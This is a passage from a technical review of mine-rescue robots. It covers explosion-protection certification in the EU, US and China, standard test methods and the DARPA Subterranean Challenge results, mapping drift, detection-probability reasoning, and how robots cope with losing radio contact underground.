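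Robot designers have good reason to want lithium-ion batteries, which are light. Trevits and colleagues reported a decision to replace Gemini-Scout's nickel-metal hydride batteries with lithium-ion to save weight. Falling rock or a hot passage could damage the new batteries, and switching the robot off would not stop a thermal runaway that had already started.

Intrinsic safety limits the energy in a circuit so that no spark or hot surface can ignite gas, even after specified faults, and it needs no heavy box. Homce, Waynert and colleagues report in *A Comparison of U.S. Mining Industry Criteria for Intrinsically Safe Apparatus* that assessors test circuits with up to two faults at once for the highest level, "ia", and with only one for the next level, "ib". This approach suits equipment that needs little power. The cameras, gas sensors and two-way audio on MSRBOTS are intrinsically safe.

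Intrinsic safety, which keeps a circuit's power too low for its sparks to ignite gas, does not suit the motors of a heavy robot. In *Probability of Resistive Spark Ignition Caused by Very Low Currents*, sparks from simple circuits did not ignite methane below 2 amps at 20 volts (40 watts) or below 0.15 amps at 40 volts (6 watts). TeleRescuer can pull with a force of 1,200 newtons and drive at 0.5 metres per second, and doing both at once would take 600 watts. The limits for a real motor are lower still, because circuits need a safety margin and motor windings store energy. Heavy robots like MSRBOTS therefore combine intrinsically safe sensors with motors in steel housings.

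### What the rules allow in explosive gas

The European Union divides mining equipment into two categories. Category M1 equipment may stay switched on in explosive gas, but it must remain safe if one of two independent protections fails, or if two independent faults occur. Operators must switch off category M2 equipment when methane reaches a limit set by national rules, usually between 1 and 2.5 per cent.

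Robots that need powerful motors have trouble reaching M1. Novák and colleagues explain that a flameproof enclosure by itself gives only M2, so they also sealed TeleRescuer's enclosure against gas and put a methane detector inside. The robot can keep driving through explosive gas as long as the seals hold. If methane inside reaches 0.5 per cent, the detector cuts the power. That concentration is well below the level at which a spark from the switch could ignite the gas.

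The detector uses no software, so a programming error cannot stop it working. Two separate circuits check the sensor's signal, and either can cut the power if the methane reading is too high or the sensor fails. OBAC, a Polish certification body, approved the general concept and suggested small changes, but this was only a qualified opinion, and TeleRescuer had no certificate in 2018. Full certification was very expensive and was not a goal of the project.

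Another way to reach M1 is to avoid electric motors. Zhao and colleagues mention GMRI, a pneumatic robot designed for this category, but warn that any gas it leaked would mix with the air in the passage, which could be a problem for a robot meant to measure that air.

These categories are based on IEC 60079, a series of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission. European countries use versions of it, and Novák and colleagues describe China's GB3836 standards as identical to it. The series puts equipment for mines with methane or coal dust in Group I and equipment for other industries in Group II. A walking robot or drone certified for an oil refinery would be in Group II, so its certificate would not cover a coal mine. Rescuers offered an "explosion-proof" robot therefore need to check its group as well as its level of protection.

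Some regulators also match equipment to the gas expected in each part of a mine. Homce and colleagues describe the system in Queensland, Australia, where portable intrinsically safe equipment must meet the "ia" level wherever methane is likely to exceed 2 per cent, while the less strict "ib" level is enough between 0.5 and 2 per cent. After an explosion, those zones may no longer match the gas in the mine, so a rescue robot would need to meet the "ia" level unless fresh readings showed otherwise.

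The United States long relied on its own requirements in Part 18. MSHA's *Evaluation of International Electrotechnical Commission's Standards for Explosion-Proof Enclosures*, from 2006, accepted the international standards for those enclosures only with modifications. Since 9 January 2025, manufacturers have been able to choose between Part 18's older requirements and eight American standards based on IEC 60079, but US rules do not accept the international originals as they stand. At the start of December 2026, MSHA still listed the rule allowing this choice as its latest completed rule on Part 18.

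MSHA had proposed accepting six of the originals as well, but dropped them after UL, a US safety organisation, objected that they allowed weaker wiring and less frequent factory checks. UL publishes some of the American versions, so it had an interest in the outcome, but MSHA agreed with its objections. The comparison by Homce and colleagues gives less reason for concern. They found 11 substantive points on which MSHA's own criteria for intrinsic safety were stricter than the IEC-based ones, but could not establish whether these made any difference to safety. Mines in Australia and South Africa had used the international standards effectively. But the comparison covered only portable, intrinsically safe devices, so it offers little evidence about a heavy robot's motor housings.

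The new rule is only a limited help for robots. MSHA accepts only the highest level of protection under each standard. For flameproof enclosures that is "da", which applies only to the sensors in portable gas detectors. The mining equipment maker Komatsu asked MSHA to accept the next level, "db", and MSHA refused. A robot's flameproof motor housings therefore still have to meet Part 18's older requirements. A foreign certificate does not replace MSHA approval for any part of the robot. Manufacturers also have to submit later changes for approval, such as adding a mapping sensor to an approved robot.

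A US "permissible" approval is also not equivalent to M1, so it does not establish that a robot could stay switched on in explosive gas under European rules. Komatsu pointed out that flameproof equipment with MSHA approval would not meet the criteria for places where explosive gas is present continuously or for long periods. It argued that this was acceptable because US rules require equipment to shut down at 2 per cent methane.

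### Approved and unapproved robots

The table compares four robots. A person drives V2 and Gemini-Scout by remote control. MSRBOTS and TeleRescuer can do some steering themselves.

| Robot | Weight | Protection | Approval | In methane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | Over 540 kg | Explosion-proof motors | US, 2004 | Approved for use anywhere in an underground coal mine |
| MSRBOTS | 430 kg each | Steel housings; intrinsically safe sensors | China | Sensors worked in a test room full of methane |
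| Gemini-Scout | About 90 kg | Explosion-proof housings | None in 2018 | Powers down at a high concentration |
| TeleRescuer | 590 kg | Sealed flameproof body with methane detectors | None in 2018 | Designed to keep driving, with its laser scanner off |

V2, still the only approved robot in the United States in 2018, cost MSHA $265,000.

MSRBOTS passed tests at a Chinese certification centre, including an explosion test of the main housing and motor shells. Mine rescuers who trained with the robots found them heavy and inconvenient to transport, and wanted them faster. A team of five would weigh more than two tonnes. The robots also leave behind relay boxes to extend their communications, and each box needs its own explosion-proof shell.

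People use the terms loosely, as descriptions of Gemini-Scout show. Zhao and colleagues call it intrinsically safe. Deuel and colleagues, who built it, say they followed US guidelines for explosion-proof design and that it can work in explosive air. But Trevits and colleagues say it was not permissible. Gemini-Scout weighs far less than the two approved robots, but because it was not approved, it does not prove that a light robot can meet the rules.

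These approvals provide little information about autonomy. The operators of MSRBOTS preferred remote control among obstacles and a semi-automatic mode for simple driving, and rarely used the fully automatic mode. The same housing protects the robot whether or not a person is steering, but a robot that steers itself needs more sensors. Zhao and colleagues note that any sensors they add must be intrinsically safe.

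The TeleRescuer robot's engineers could not buy a laser scanner with enough explosion protection, so the one they used must be switched off wherever there is a risk of explosion. They considered this acceptable because mapping was not essential to the mission. But the robot also needs the scanner to return automatically when it loses contact with its operator. In explosive gas, the operator could still drive the robot remotely, but it could not return by itself if contact were lost.

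### When a robot should switch itself off

Gemini-Scout powers down in methane, which removes an ignition source but also stops the robot from sending pictures and readings. Methane tends to build up where the ventilation has failed, which is often where rescuers most need information.

It is hard to choose the methane level at which a robot should shut down. A robot with a 1 per cent limit would stop well before methane reached the 5 per cent needed for an explosion in clean air. The air leaving the Sago mine contained 1.5 per cent methane, so a robot with that limit could have shut down there, while one with a 2 per cent limit could have continued. But after a blast, coal dust in the air can lower the methane needed for an explosion to 2 per cent or less, and the robot's tracks might stir up more dust, so a 2 per cent limit may be too high.

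The height of a robot's methane sensor matters because methane collects under the roof. If the sensor is mounted low and the lights and cameras are on a tall mast, the lights and cameras could be in explosive gas while the sensor below measures a safe level. MSRBOTS can raise its methane sensor from 0.4 to 1.7 metres.

The robot must shut down early and in the right order. TeleRescuer's detector first alerts the control system so that it can stop the motors and reduce the current before the power goes off. The power then stays off until someone operates a switch. This prevents the robot from restarting in gas, but if the switch is only on the robot, rescuers cannot restart it from the base after a false alarm.

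A robot could reduce the risk of being stranded by turning back before it reaches its shutdown limit. Suppose methane rises steadily from 1 to 2 per cent over 20 metres. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would have 40 seconds after passing the 1 per cent mark to turn round before it reached 2 per cent. This would not help if a roof fall released gas around the robot, or if gas had built up behind it. An operator might notice an unusual rise and turn the robot back early, but a robot out of contact can only follow the rules its designers gave it.

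It could also switch off its motors and leave intrinsically safe sensors and a radio running. Mine rescuers in Poland told TeleRescuer's designers that they wanted a robot that could stay idle for several hours to several days, and Novák and colleagues suggest using one as a remote measuring station. A stranded robot could then at least warn rescuers if the gas was getting worse. The radio and its battery would also have to be safe in explosive gas.

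Drones have fewer options. Cutting a drone's power makes it fall, which could damage its battery, and the drone may not be allowed to land in a gassy passage.

A robot that meets M1 avoids most of this problem because it can keep working in explosive gas until one of its protections fails. M1 is therefore a better target than M2 for robots sent beyond the reach of people or radio, despite the extra weight and expense. An M2 robot makes more sense close to the fresh air base, where rescuers have a better chance of retrieving it.

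### Sending in a robot without a certificate

Because certification exists to protect people, sending in an uncertified robot is reasonable in principle if an explosion could harm no one alive and would destroy only equipment. Those conditions are hard to meet in a rescue.

Any assessment of the ignition risk has to include everyone an explosion could reach. Coal dust can carry a local methane explosion through large sections of a mine, according to *Explosion Hazards Of Coal Dust In The Presence Of Methane*. The explosion could reach rescuers at an underground fresh air base, and it might reach people near a shaft or tunnel entrance. Managers would have to withdraw them first, which could delay the rescue.

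Managers would also have to know that nobody was alive further in. At Sago, one miner was still alive when rescuers arrived after two days. At Pike River, managers sent in unprotected robots while they still hoped to find survivors. Rescuers who send a robot to look for survivors cannot justify the risk by assuming that everyone is dead. The argument works better for recovering bodies, although an explosion could still destroy evidence and make the mine more dangerous for later teams.

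Rescuers have a stronger case for sending in a robot when they can show that the air will not explode, as at Crandall Canyon, where tests had found no significant methane. A mine with too little oxygen for an explosion might also be suitable, but only while fresh air stays out. In either case, rescuers need to know what the air is like along the robot's whole route, and they cannot learn that from a single borehole sample.

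Regulators sometimes allow exceptions. MSHA (2025) proposed letting surveyors use nonpermissible electronic instruments in high-hazard areas of coal mines if the instruments meet technical requirements and the surveyors follow set conditions. Mine operators had previously needed to petition for permission. The proposal was still on MSHA's list in December 2026. A similar rule for rescue robots could set gas limits and require people to withdraw. But a robot out of contact would need a reliable automatic cut-off, because nobody could switch it off when the gas rises, as a surveyor can with an instrument.

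The risk also grows with the size of the team. If each uncertified robot had a 1 per cent chance of igniting the gas, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five robots would ignite it would be about 5 per cent. A shared fault could increase the risk further. For example, if all five used the same unreliable methane sensor, they might all keep running in explosive gas.

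## Testing whether robots can travel, map and find people

Besides being safe in gas, a rescue robot has to travel through debris, keep track of its position and find people. Engineers test these abilities by running robots repeatedly over standard obstacles, sending whole teams through underground courses, and simulating conditions that are hard to build. The standard tests mostly cover remote control, but the best evidence about autonomy comes from DARPA's underground contest.

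### Standard tests for response robots

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has led the development of more than 50 test methods for robots used by emergency services and the military. ASTM International, a standards body, publishes the methods through its committee E54 on homeland security. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, the methods cover remotely operated ground, aerial and maritime robots, so a result depends on the operator as well as the robot.

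Each method specifies an apparatus, a procedure, a metric and a fault condition. The apparatus is a cheap obstacle or task that any test site can copy, such as ramps, stairs, hurdles, sand, gravel or a stepfield, which is a bed of square wooden posts standing on end at heights of 10 to 50 centimetres. The metric might be the number of successful repetitions or the distance covered per minute.

The speed test in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) requires the operator to drive laps around two obstacles while keeping the robot astride a 24-metre rope. Each completed lap scores a point unless the rope becomes visible beside the robot, anyone touches the robot, or anyone helps the operator by sight or sound.

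NIST encourages developers to practise these tests in advance. In a full assessment, the developer also supplies an expert operator to get the best performance from the robot. A rescue team's own operator will usually do worse, so a published result is closer to the robot's best performance than to what the team should expect. NIST suggests measuring trainees against the expert's score, with 80 per cent of it as the threshold for calling someone an expert.

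ASTM keeps revising and adding to its tests. It updated the sand test in 2024 and the gravel test in 2025. Its camera test, *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Sensing* (2024), covers pictures that a vision algorithm interprets as well as those shown to an operator. ASTM also added a landing and take-off test for drones, *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Aerial Response Robot Capabilities* (2025), and a test of how well a robot can rotate objects, *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities* (2026).

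Some of the tests that matter most underground have taken longer. ASTM's *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots* still listed tests for mud, thermal cameras, flight through confined spaces and indoor mapping as drafts, though the list predates the two newest tests. Mud hampered the searches at Crandall Canyon and in Nepal. ASTM began the mapping draft in April 2023 because no existing standard covered robots that move through and map confined indoor spaces, according to *New Test Method for Evaluating Ground and Aerial Response Robot Capabilities* (2023). Testers would place half-cylinder markers around a building and compare the robot's map with a more precise one.

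### What a clean record proves

NIST usually aims for 80 per cent reliability with 80 per cent confidence. A robot meets this target with no faults in 10 repetitions, one fault in 20, or three faults in 30. If testers start with 10 repetitions and extend to 20 or 30 when faults occur, a robot that truly succeeds only 80 per cent of the time has about a 19.5 per cent chance of passing, just under the 20 per cent that 80 per cent confidence allows.

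Rescuers may want stronger evidence than that. If a robot's true reliability is r, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is rⁿ. The 95 per cent lower bound is the reliability at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

rⁿ = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Reliability supported at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
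| 299 | 99% |

These figures assume a perfect record. After a single failure, it takes 46 runs to support 90 per cent.

The bound applies to one repetition of one task, and a mission involves many repetitions. A robot that clears each obstacle 90 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of clearing 20 in a row. At 99 per cent per obstacle, the chance rises to 82 per cent. The difference between 30 clean runs and 299 therefore matters for a robot that has to travel a kilometre through debris.

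The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the runs rescuers care about, so three hundred runs without a failure on dry gravel put no bound on the failure rate in wet clay.

### Searching a maze for printed rings

ASTM's search test comes closest to finding people. *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities* (2022) describes a labyrinth of four hallways, three rooms and four alcoves, which can be lit or dark. The operator cannot see or hear the robot and has to rely on its camera. In a larger maze, the operator does not know where the targets are. Testers can also use a real building.

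The targets are printed rings with a gap, like the letter C, nested in decreasing sizes. To score, the operator must say which way the gaps point. Each target sits inside a bucket or pipe, so the robot has to line up its camera. A set contains 40 targets, some near the floor and others as high as the walls. Testers first count the targets inspected, then record how small a gap the operator could make out and how long the search took. ASTM leaves the pass mark to users.

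NIST's results from a 2011 maze test show that operators can fail to recognise many of the targets their robots find. The 16 robots with results found between 65 and 100 per cent of 20 targets. Their operators correctly identified between 26 and 100 per cent of the targets found, and for half of the robots they identified 67 per cent or less. Cameras have improved since 2011, so the numbers are out of date, but a search can still miss a target, or find it and fail to identify it.

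The test is less suitable for robots that steer themselves. ASTM does not count a fault if a robot's software crashes and the operator restarts it remotely. That is fair for a robot on a cable, but a robot out of contact would stay where it was until someone reached it. A test of autonomy should therefore count the same crash as a failure.

### How a robot's map goes wrong

A robot that finds someone also has to report where they are. SLAM software works out how far a robot has moved by comparing each new scan of its surroundings with earlier ones. In a straight tunnel with smooth walls, a laser scanner (lidar) can easily detect a metre of sideways movement because the distances to the walls change. But after a metre of forward movement, the new scan looks almost the same as the last, so the software can underestimate the movement. These errors add up along the tunnel.

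*Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) describes a wheeled robot in an underground pipe whose lidar map came out severely compressed for this reason. Even if the software misses only two centimetres in every metre, a robot 1.5 kilometres into a tunnel will be 30 metres from where its map puts it. A robot can correct the drift when it returns to a place it recognises, but in a tunnel with one entrance, that may not happen until it is on its way out.

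Smoke and dust reduce the contrast in camera images and degrade lidar scans. According to *CompSLAM* (2025), mapping software for mines must handle uniform passages as well as darkness, dust and smoke. These conditions can occur together after an accident, so a camera that would normally compensate for lidar in a uniform passage may fail when it is needed.

More sensors can help. *LP-ICP* (2025) compared methods using data that a walking robot collected during the DARPA final. Methods that relied on lidar lost accuracy in long passages. Software that also used a camera, and detected when the lidar could not measure movement in some direction, was significantly more accurate.

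In *FIRE-LIVWO*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the China University of Mining and Technology combined lidar, a camera and motion sensors with radar and a wheel-speed sensor, and tested this broader combination in real coal mines. Their software calculates how well the lidar scan determines the robot's position in each direction. If the scan leaves movement along the tunnel uncertain, the software adds the wheel-speed data. If smoke obscures the camera, it adds data from the radar, which penetrates smoke and can measure the robot's speed directly.

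The system was more accurate than the methods Hu and colleagues compared it with, but its average position error was still 5.677 metres. A rescue borehole drilled that far from the right place could miss a narrow passage. Wheel sensors can also overestimate how far a robot has moved if its wheels spin in mud, and they don't work on drones.

### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge (2018–2021) tested robots on travel, mapping, communication and detection together. Teams searched a tunnel course in research mines in Pittsburgh in 2019 and an urban course at a nuclear power plant in Washington state in 2020. DARPA canceled the cave event because of the pandemic. The final took place in September 2021 in a large cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, on a course with tunnel, urban and cave sections.

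Robots looked for objects such as backpacks, drills, mobile phones, sources of carbon dioxide and heated mannequins that represented survivors. A team scored a point only if it named the right type of object and gave its position to within five metres. In the earlier events, teams had 40 attempts to report 20 objects and lost a point for reporting an object twice, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021).

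In the final, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, and only one person could supervise the robots. Finalists give different limits on the number of reports a team could submit. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives 40, while *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) gives 45. Either limit gave teams a strong reason to check a detection before submitting it.

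CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 each scored 23 points, for 58 per cent of the objects. MARBLE scored 18, Explorer 17, CoSTAR 13 and CTU-CRAS-NORLAB seven. Two self-funded teams, Coordinated Robotics and Robotika, scored two each. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that CERBERUS won the tie-break and the $2 million prize because it scored its last point with more than a minute left, while CSIRO Data61 scored its last with under 30 seconds to go.

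Results varied a good deal from run to run. In a 30-minute preliminary run, CoSTAR's robots travelled 1.63 kilometres and found 11 of 20 objects. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that in the final, faults in the robots' own drive systems prevented the team from deploying them as planned, and it found 13 of 40. The faults were unrelated to the autonomy equipment the team had added, but they would hinder a rescue as much as a navigation failure would.

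### What one team's robots missed

MARBLE, a team from the University of Colorado, published a detailed account of what happened to all 40 objects. The team used two wheeled and two walking robots under supervised autonomy. The supervisor intervened five times during the hour, including once to steer a robot through fog. Biggie and colleagues report the following losses.

| Stage | Objects left | What happened to the others |
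|---|---|---|
| On the course | 40 | |
| Robots came near | 25 | 15 lay in areas the robots did not explore |
| Team reported | 19 | The detection software failed to report six |
| Scored | 18 | One location was wrong by more than five metres |

Most of the losses occurred because the robots failed to get there. The software did not plan routes through some low or narrow spaces because the engineers had chosen cautious settings to keep the robots safe. It also did not plan routes down stairs that a robot first approached from above, because the lidar's field of view did not extend far enough downwards. One walking robot slipped in the cave, lost track of its position and then mapped a long, winding corridor that did not exist. People who walked the course afterwards also slipped on that surface.

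The supervisor made up for many of the software's failures. Of the 18 objects scored, the robots reported 11 correctly by themselves. The supervisor spotted five more in video images and corrected the positions of the other two. Six objects went unreported. The base station received information about three of them, but the supervisor was busy and missed it. The other three were in places where the robots could not communicate with the base.

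Detection depended heavily on the examples used to train the software. MARBLE trained its software on an air vent with white sides. In the final, it failed to detect any vent correctly and mistook many white walls for vents. For the phones, a robot that picked up a strong enough radio signal reported its own position as the phone's, and one of these reports was more than 19 metres out. Such signals could help rescuers roughly locate a miner whom cameras cannot see.

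The team did better with mannequins. The course contained three, and MARBLE scored the two that its robots reached. By the formula above, two successes in two attempts show only that the detection rate is at least 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### What "nobody found" means

Rescuers should treat a robot's report that it found nobody as a measurement that can be wrong. How much the report should change their minds depends on the probability of detection, which is the chance that the search would find a person who is there.

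Let p be the chance, before the search, that a person is in the section, and let d be the probability of detection. Assume that the robot never mistakes something else for a person. It can then report nobody either because the section is empty, with probability 1 − p, or because it missed the person, with probability p(1 − d). Together these add up to 1 − pd. After a report of "nobody found", the chance that a person is still there is therefore

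p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose that p is 0.6 and d is 0.8. In 100 such searches, 60 sections would contain a person, and the robot would find 48 of them and miss 12. The other 40 would be empty. Of the 52 reports of "nobody found", 12 would be wrong, or 23 per cent. Few managers would abandon a section with that chance of a living person in it.

| Probability of detection | Chance that someone is still there, starting from 60 per cent |
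|---|---|
| 20% | 55% |
| 45% | 45% |
| 72% | 30% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 95% | 7% |
| 99% | 1.5% |

MARBLE's results show why managers need to know which areas the robots have searched. The team scored 45 per cent of all the objects on the course, but 72 per cent of those its robots came near. Managers can use the higher figure if a reliable map shows that a robot went everywhere in a section, but the lower one is the better guide if they know only that it entered. Both figures come from a single run and mostly concern objects, so they only illustrate what d might be for a person.

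The formula can also help managers decide where to look next. Suppose a missing miner must be in one of two sections, with a 60 per cent chance of being in the first. If a robot with a detection probability of 0.8 searches the first and finds nobody, the chance that the miner is in the second rises from 40 to 77 per cent.

A second search of the same section helps only if it can find people the first one missed. If the two searches are independent, each with d = 0.8, and neither finds anyone, the chance that someone is still there falls to about 6 per cent. But if the first robot missed the person because mud hid them, a second robot with the same camera will probably miss them too, and the figure stays close to 23 per cent. Sending a robot with a different kind of sensor is therefore more useful than sending a second identical robot.

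To reduce the remaining chance from 60 per cent to 5 per cent in one search, a robot would need a detection probability of about 96.5 per cent. To demonstrate that with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to find the person in every one of about 85 attempts.

Designers can raise the probability of detection by making the software less strict about what counts as a person, but this also causes more false alarms. Robinson and colleagues report that CSIRO had to accept many false alarms for its detectors to perform adequately in unfamiliar places. The robots combined repeated sightings of an object before reporting it, to avoid flooding the supervisor with reports. A false alarm that would use up an attempt in a contest could, in a mine, send rescuers into danger when nobody is there.

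### People covered in mud or dust

A survivor of an explosion or flood may lie partly buried under mud or dust, the same colour as the floor. Neither test described above measures d for such a person. ASTM's printed rings have sharp edges and strong contrast. DARPA's mannequins had a recognisable shape and gave off heat, so even a perfect score on them would not show how well a robot finds someone whose shape and heat are hidden. The drone searches of Nepal's muddy tunnels had the same limitation.

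The way developers choose training images could make detectors less reliable in smoke. CERBERUS's engineers collected images in dusty places, looked for conditions in which their software failed, and labelled more than 40,000 images of the contest objects. But they removed images with heavy dust or smoke, or with extreme motion blur. That may have been sensible for the contest, since a nearly blank image is of little use in training. However, it makes the detector's performance in clearer air a poor guide to its performance in thick smoke.

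Mud can cover a robot's camera as well as the person it is looking for. Robin Murphy told Communications of the ACM (*Robots Gear Up For Disaster Response*) that at Crandall Canyon her group steered the borehole robot under dripping water and turned it face up to rinse off some of the mud. A robot searching by itself would need to recognise that its lens was dirty, or it might report that a passage was empty when mud had blocked its view.

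A useful trial would place warm mannequins in a wet tunnel, cover them with mud to different depths, and leave some parts of the tunnel empty. Someone other than the robot's builders should hide the mannequins. Testers would then record the detection rate, d, separately for each depth of mud and density of smoke, because an average over easy and hard cases could conceal a rate near zero for the people who most need help.

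### Testing combinations of conditions

Conditions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A drone might avoid obstacles in good light and turn corners in the dark, but hit an obstacle just round a dark corner. In situation coverage testing, testers list the conditions a robot may meet and check how many combinations their tests have included.

*Making Autonomous Drones Safer Through Situation Coverage based Safety Testing* (Proma, 2025) describes SCALOFT, an early version of situation coverage testing for mine drones, developed at the University of York. It uses a simulated mine based on laser scans. Five yes-or-no questions define each situation: is it dark, is a person nearby, is there an obstacle, is the drone's next waypoint close to a wall, and must the drone turn a corner? The possible combinations of answers give 32 situations.

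SCALOFT picks situations at random, flies a simulated drone through them and records a safety violation if the drone crashes or fails to slow down near a person. To check the method, the researchers deliberately introduced faults. One delayed the drone's recognition of a person, another made it falsely predict a crash, and a third made it overshoot its destination. SCALOFT detected a violation in each case.

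These results show that the method can catch known faults in simulation, but they do not estimate how safe a real drone is. Random selection also covers the situations slowly, taking about 130 flights on average to include all 32 at least once. Supporting a claim of 90 per cent reliability in each situation would take 30 flights without a failure in each, or 960 in total.

Choosing which conditions to list is harder. The first version leaves out smoke, dust, water and lost contact. Adding those four as yes-or-no conditions would raise the number of situations to 512 and still wouldn't capture how dense the smoke is. Proma plans to add more factors and to concentrate on plausible or high-risk situations. Proma also plans to use Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how evenly the tests are spread, but had not yet implemented or assessed it in August 2025. An even spread may not be the best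 goal for rescue, because some situations are both common and deadly and should be tested in far more flights than others.

### How far a course can stand in for a disaster

Around 2010, Murphy objected to much of this kind of evidence. She told Communications of the ACM that every disaster is different, that "robots never get used exactly the way you think they will", and that developers often test them in unrealistically easy laboratory conditions. Howie Choset, who builds snake robots at Carnegie Mellon University, said that at a rubble pile in Texas, his robots failed to get over small obstacles he had expected them to clear.

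The DARPA final gives the objection some support. Before it, CERBERUS field-tested its robots for 86 days at 15 sites in four countries. The engineers tried to go somewhere different each month to avoid tuning the robots to one place. MARBLE practised for two months in five environments. Even so, the best teams located only 23 of 40 objects on a course they had not seen.

Murphy still expected NIST's work on standard tests to be a big help. A test can reveal a weakness without reproducing a disaster. If a robot shorts out in a shallow trough of water, rescuers have good reason to keep it out of a wet mine. A pass is harder to interpret, because it supports using the robot only in conditions like those of the test.

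Testers can narrow the gap by basing test conditions on the accident record. The rails that stopped V2 at Sago, the water that stopped the army robot at Pike River and the bends that troubled pilots in Nepal would be cheap to reproduce. Testers can also keep the layout secret. DARPA rearranged its course before each run of the final event and barred teams from reusing maps from earlier runs. A rescue service could do the same in a disused mine, and have its own operators run the robots instead of the developer's experts.

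## What the robot does when it loses contact

A robot that travels far into a mine, cave or tunnel will probably lose its radio link. Rescuers can then no longer steer it, see its pictures or switch it off, so its behaviour depends on rules people chose before launch. Researchers at the University of York found that even a seemingly obvious rule, sending the robot home automatically, is difficult to design and harder to show to be safe.

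### Why radio fails underground

Rock absorbs radio waves, so a signal travels mainly along the open passage and weakens at each bend. *NeBula* (2021), which describes team CoSTAR's robots for the DARPA contest, attributes the weakening to limited lines of sight and the complicated way signals interact with their surroundings. Waves that bounce off the walls travel slightly different distances to the receiver, so they can cancel each other out. At 5.8 gigahertz, the frequency CERBERUS used in the DARPA final, a wavelength is about five centimetres, so moving an antenna two or three centimetres can turn a strong signal into a weak one. *CERBERUS* (2022), which covers the team's earlier rounds, adds that two radios close together can have a worse link than two further apart.

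Lower frequencies usually reach further but carry less data. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* describes three radio links, which carry 50 megabits a second at short range, 1 megabit at medium range and 432 bits at long range. A 100-kilobyte photograph would take less than a second on the medium-range link and about 31 minutes on the long-range one. But a ten-byte order to return would take about a fifth of a second on the long-range link, and the team used that link to call back robots that had left medium range.

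A robot can lose its video link and still obey simple orders, but driving it remotely takes a much better connection. Biggie and colleagues report that in the DARPA final, MARBLE's supervisor spent 200 seconds trying to drive a walking robot down some stairs and failed because the link was intermittent.

| Link | Setting | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Scout, radio | Working coal mine, uneven floor | Over 500 feet (150 m) |
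| Gemini-Scout, radio | Test mine, straight and mostly flat | Over 1,100 feet (335 m) |
| Gemini-Scout, fibre-optic cable | Round the corners of coal pillars | Over 2,600 feet (790 m) |
| CERBERUS, relay on the ground | Straight tunnel, near-ideal conditions | 100 m per relay |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, medium-range radio with relays | DARPA contest | Roughly 300 m |

The radios differ, so the table cannot show which design is best. Gemini-Scout's radio reached more than twice as far in one mine as in another, so rescuers cannot rely on a range measured elsewhere.

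### Cables, relays and trips back into range

A fibre-optic cable avoids the radio problem, and Gemini-Scout's spool can hold up to a kilometre of it, according to Trevits and colleagues. But a robot can snag or run over its own cable, and in a team it could also run over the others' cables. CERBERUS combined cable and radio. A wheeled rover could unwind 300 metres of fibre and carry a radio at the far end, which the walking robots used to communicate with the base.

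Robots can also drop relays, small radios that pass the signal along. At CERBERUS's spacing of 100 metres, it would take 14 relays to reach a robot 1.5 kilometres in, the distance to the accident site in Sikkim. If each relay had a 99 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the whole chain would work 87 per cent of the time. Placing relays every 50 metres would let the signal skip any single failed relay, but would take 29 relays. CERBERUS's relays had two-hour batteries, enough for a contest but not for a rescue lasting days.

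Teams dropped fewer relays than they could have. In the final, CERBERUS used three of its eight, partly because the supervisor had to choose each location and was too busy, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*. CoSTAR's robots dropped relays automatically when the signal weakened, skipped locations that another relay would cover, and tried again if a relay jammed.

A robot can serve as a relay and move if the signal changes. But it cannot search while it is parked, and if it leaves, the robots beyond it may lose contact.

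The remaining option is to let robots work out of range and bring their findings back. CSIRO Data61 moved to this approach after planning a long chain of relays, as *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) explains. At the urban event, its robots dropped only a few relays, and most data travelled through the robots' own radios or arrived when the robots returned.

Teams chose different rules for when a robot should come back:

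| Team | Rule |
|---|---|
| CERBERUS | Retreat when the link drops, unless the supervisor has allowed time to explore out of range (5 to 13 minutes in the final) |
| CoSTAR | Retrace the route after more than 10 minutes out of range |
| MARBLE | Return with three unreported finds, or after five minutes of exploring with one |
| PLUTO | Return when a time limit runs out |

CERBERUS's robots had as much time to return as to explore, so a robot with 13 minutes to explore might be silent for 26 minutes. Until then, the supervisor would have no reason to worry but could not tell whether the robot was still working.

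Trips back take time away from the search, so robots need to make them short. CoSTAR's robots recorded the signal strength along their routes. When too much data had built up, a robot went to the nearest known place where the signal was at least 100 times as strong as the noise. The maximum data rate C depends on this ratio:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. With a ratio of 100, a link can carry up to 6.7 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. With a ratio of 1, it can carry only one. If the backlog did not shrink within 60 seconds, the robot tried another strong location closer to the base, according to *An Addendum to NeBula*.

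Robots also need to reconnect quickly. A robot crossing a 10-metre patch of coverage at half a metre per second has only 20 seconds to connect and send its data. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that new networking software cut MARBLE's reconnection time from tens of seconds to about one second.

More recently, *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026) has each robot estimate how much effort it would take to contact its teammates from places they have already chosen, and try only if the effort is low. In a rescue, the robot would also need to consider how important its news is. MARBLE's rule could let a robot keep exploring for five minutes after a single find. That was reasonable in a contest, but a robot that finds a living person should usually go back at once.

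### Stop, retreat, go home, land or carry on

When the link drops, the robot can stop, retreat until contact returns, go home or carry on with its task. A drone can also land. Each choice carries different risks.

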